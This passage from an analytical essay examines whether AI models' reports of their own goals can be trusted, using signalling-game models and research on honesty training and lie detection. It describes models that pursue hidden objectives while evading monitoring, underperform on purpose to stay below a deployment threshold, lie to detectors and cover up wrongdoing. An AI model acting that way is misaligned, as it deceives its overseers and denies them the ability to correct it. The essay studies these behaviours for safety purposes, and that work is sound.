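The experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this question, because it measured honesty in models with hidden objectives. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and evaded monitoring about as well, but it confessed when asked. A model can therefore be honest about an objective and still pursue it. It is uncertain whether this also holds when the objective is the model's own.

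### Goals that are hard to put into words

"Intended goals" could mean what the developers wrote down, what their training rewarded or what they would want after further thought. A model's behaviour may also vary so much with its situation that no short description fits. Even an honest answer can then mislead. Similarly, when the rules penalise literal falsehood, Bertomeu and Cheynel's analyst passes on the errors in her prescribed wording.

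In Li and colleagues' interrogations, asking whether the model had a hidden objective worked better than asking whether it had done harm, partly because booking needlessly expensive flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for details also worked better than starting with an open question.

Developers can avoid some of the vagueness by asking about particular actions, such as whether the model would share a user's location. They can then compare the answer with the model's behaviour in situations they can reproduce. Motives are harder to check. In OpenAI's tests of deliberate underperformance, most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases. The model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment. Barak and colleagues also point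 out that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem developers did not know to ask about.

### Models that do not know their goals

All of these methods work poorly if a model does not know its own goals, because a lying cost deters lies but not sincere mistakes. Suppose half of all models with bad goals don't know they have them and so deny it. Even if the other half could not lie, q would be 0.5, and a model that denied having bad goals would still have a 5.3% chance of having them.

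*Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) adds an uninformed sender to Crawford and Sobel's game. The paper uses the term "bullshitter", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for someone who neither knows nor cares about the truth. If the uninformed sender wants the highest possible action from the receiver, it always sends the top message, as it would if it knew the truth. This makes the receiver more sceptical of the top message, so informed senders use it for lower types than they otherwise would.

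With b = 0.1, for example, two messages divide types at 0.30 and remove 63% of the receiver's uncertainty if all senders are informed. If half are uninformed, the dividing line falls to 0.23 and the messages remove only 23%. An AI that has learned to say "my goals are as intended" without knowing its goals would, in the same way, make that statement less informative when better-informed AIs say it.

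An uninformed sender that prefers *low* actions can have the opposite effect. It always sends the low message, so the receiver takes a higher action in response to that message, and informed senders become more willing to use it. When b = 0.2 and one sender in ten is uninformed, the share of the receiver's uncertainty that messages remove rises from 27% to 35%. When b = 0.1, it falls from 63% to 54%, because the messages were already fairly informative and the added noise outweighs the benefit.

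This suggests that models should perhaps express doubt when they don't know their goals, so that admitting possible problems is less damaging. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as "unusually skeptical of its own self-reports" and says the model repeatedly asked for them to be verified, but that remark comes from an assessment of the model's welfare, not its goals.

The evidence on models' self-knowledge is mixed. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites research that found that models have privileged access to some information about themselves, including evidence that their internal states cause their self-reports. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. So models can sometimes describe goals they acquired in training.

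Hopkins and colleagues describe models that chose a wrong answer because it was marked with a star, then justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. The researchers suggest that the process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the real reason. Their models were also better at detecting lies in another AI's conversation than in their own. One would expect the opposite if introspection gave a model a large advantage, although reluctance to admit lying could produce the same pattern.

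### Raising the cost of lying or lowering the gain

In the yes-or-no example, the credibility of a denial depends on the lying cost relative to the gain from being believed. Suppose 90% of models have good goals, and the lying costs of the others are evenly spread between 0 and twice the gain. A model that denies having bad goals then has a 5.0% chance of having them. Doubling every lying cost or halving the gain reduces this chance to 2.6%.

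Honesty fine-tuning raises the cost of lying if it teaches a model to avoid falsehood and not just to recognise a test. Lie detectors raise it by making exposure more likely. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect their own lies and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Simply asking a large model, Qwen3-235B, whether it had lied gave scores of 0.98 to 0.99.

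Even these scores need care, because it is hard to establish that a model believed the opposite of what it said. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about a quarter changed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving find that many models trained to lie for such experiments don't verifiably hold the hidden beliefs attributed to them. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify.

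Using a lie detector during training also risks producing better liars instead of honest models, because a lie that fools the detector still earns a reward (*Avoiding AI Deception*).

OpenAI's confessions method lowers the gain from lying by letting a model keep its reward when it confesses. Developers could extend this by promising not to retrain a model solely because of what it admits, although the model would have to believe them. They could also restrict what a model can do regardless of what it says about its goals, so that it gains less from a successful lie. But the promise would limit how developers can respond to a dangerous admission, and the restrictions would give up some of the benefit of trusting a model that deserves it.

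Another approach is to ask a different sender. *Split Personality Training* puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the persona cannot change how the main model behaves. Ideally, the persona would have the main model's knowledge without its reasons to lie, but developers would need to test both assumptions.

### What developers rely on

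Developers' published safety arguments use other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from an alignment assessment and prior expectations that its models are unlikely to commit sabotage. These expectations come from experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned.

Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also relied on monitoring, security controls and audits. This argument depends on the model's limited ability to deceive, so it can hold even if the model is willing to lie, but it weakens as models get better at deception. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview therefore examines that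 model's capacity for opaque reasoning and keeping secrets.

The system card for the same model, a document describing its abilities and risks, includes cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. In the card's welfare assessment, Anthropic considers the model's self-reports alongside its behaviour and probes of its internal states. A goal report could also be used as one piece of evidence among several, but the other evidence must not depend on the model's honesty too. If an audit consists largely of interviewing the model, the same lie may be behind both the model's denial and the audit's favourable result, and a developer who treats them as separate evidence may be counting it twice.
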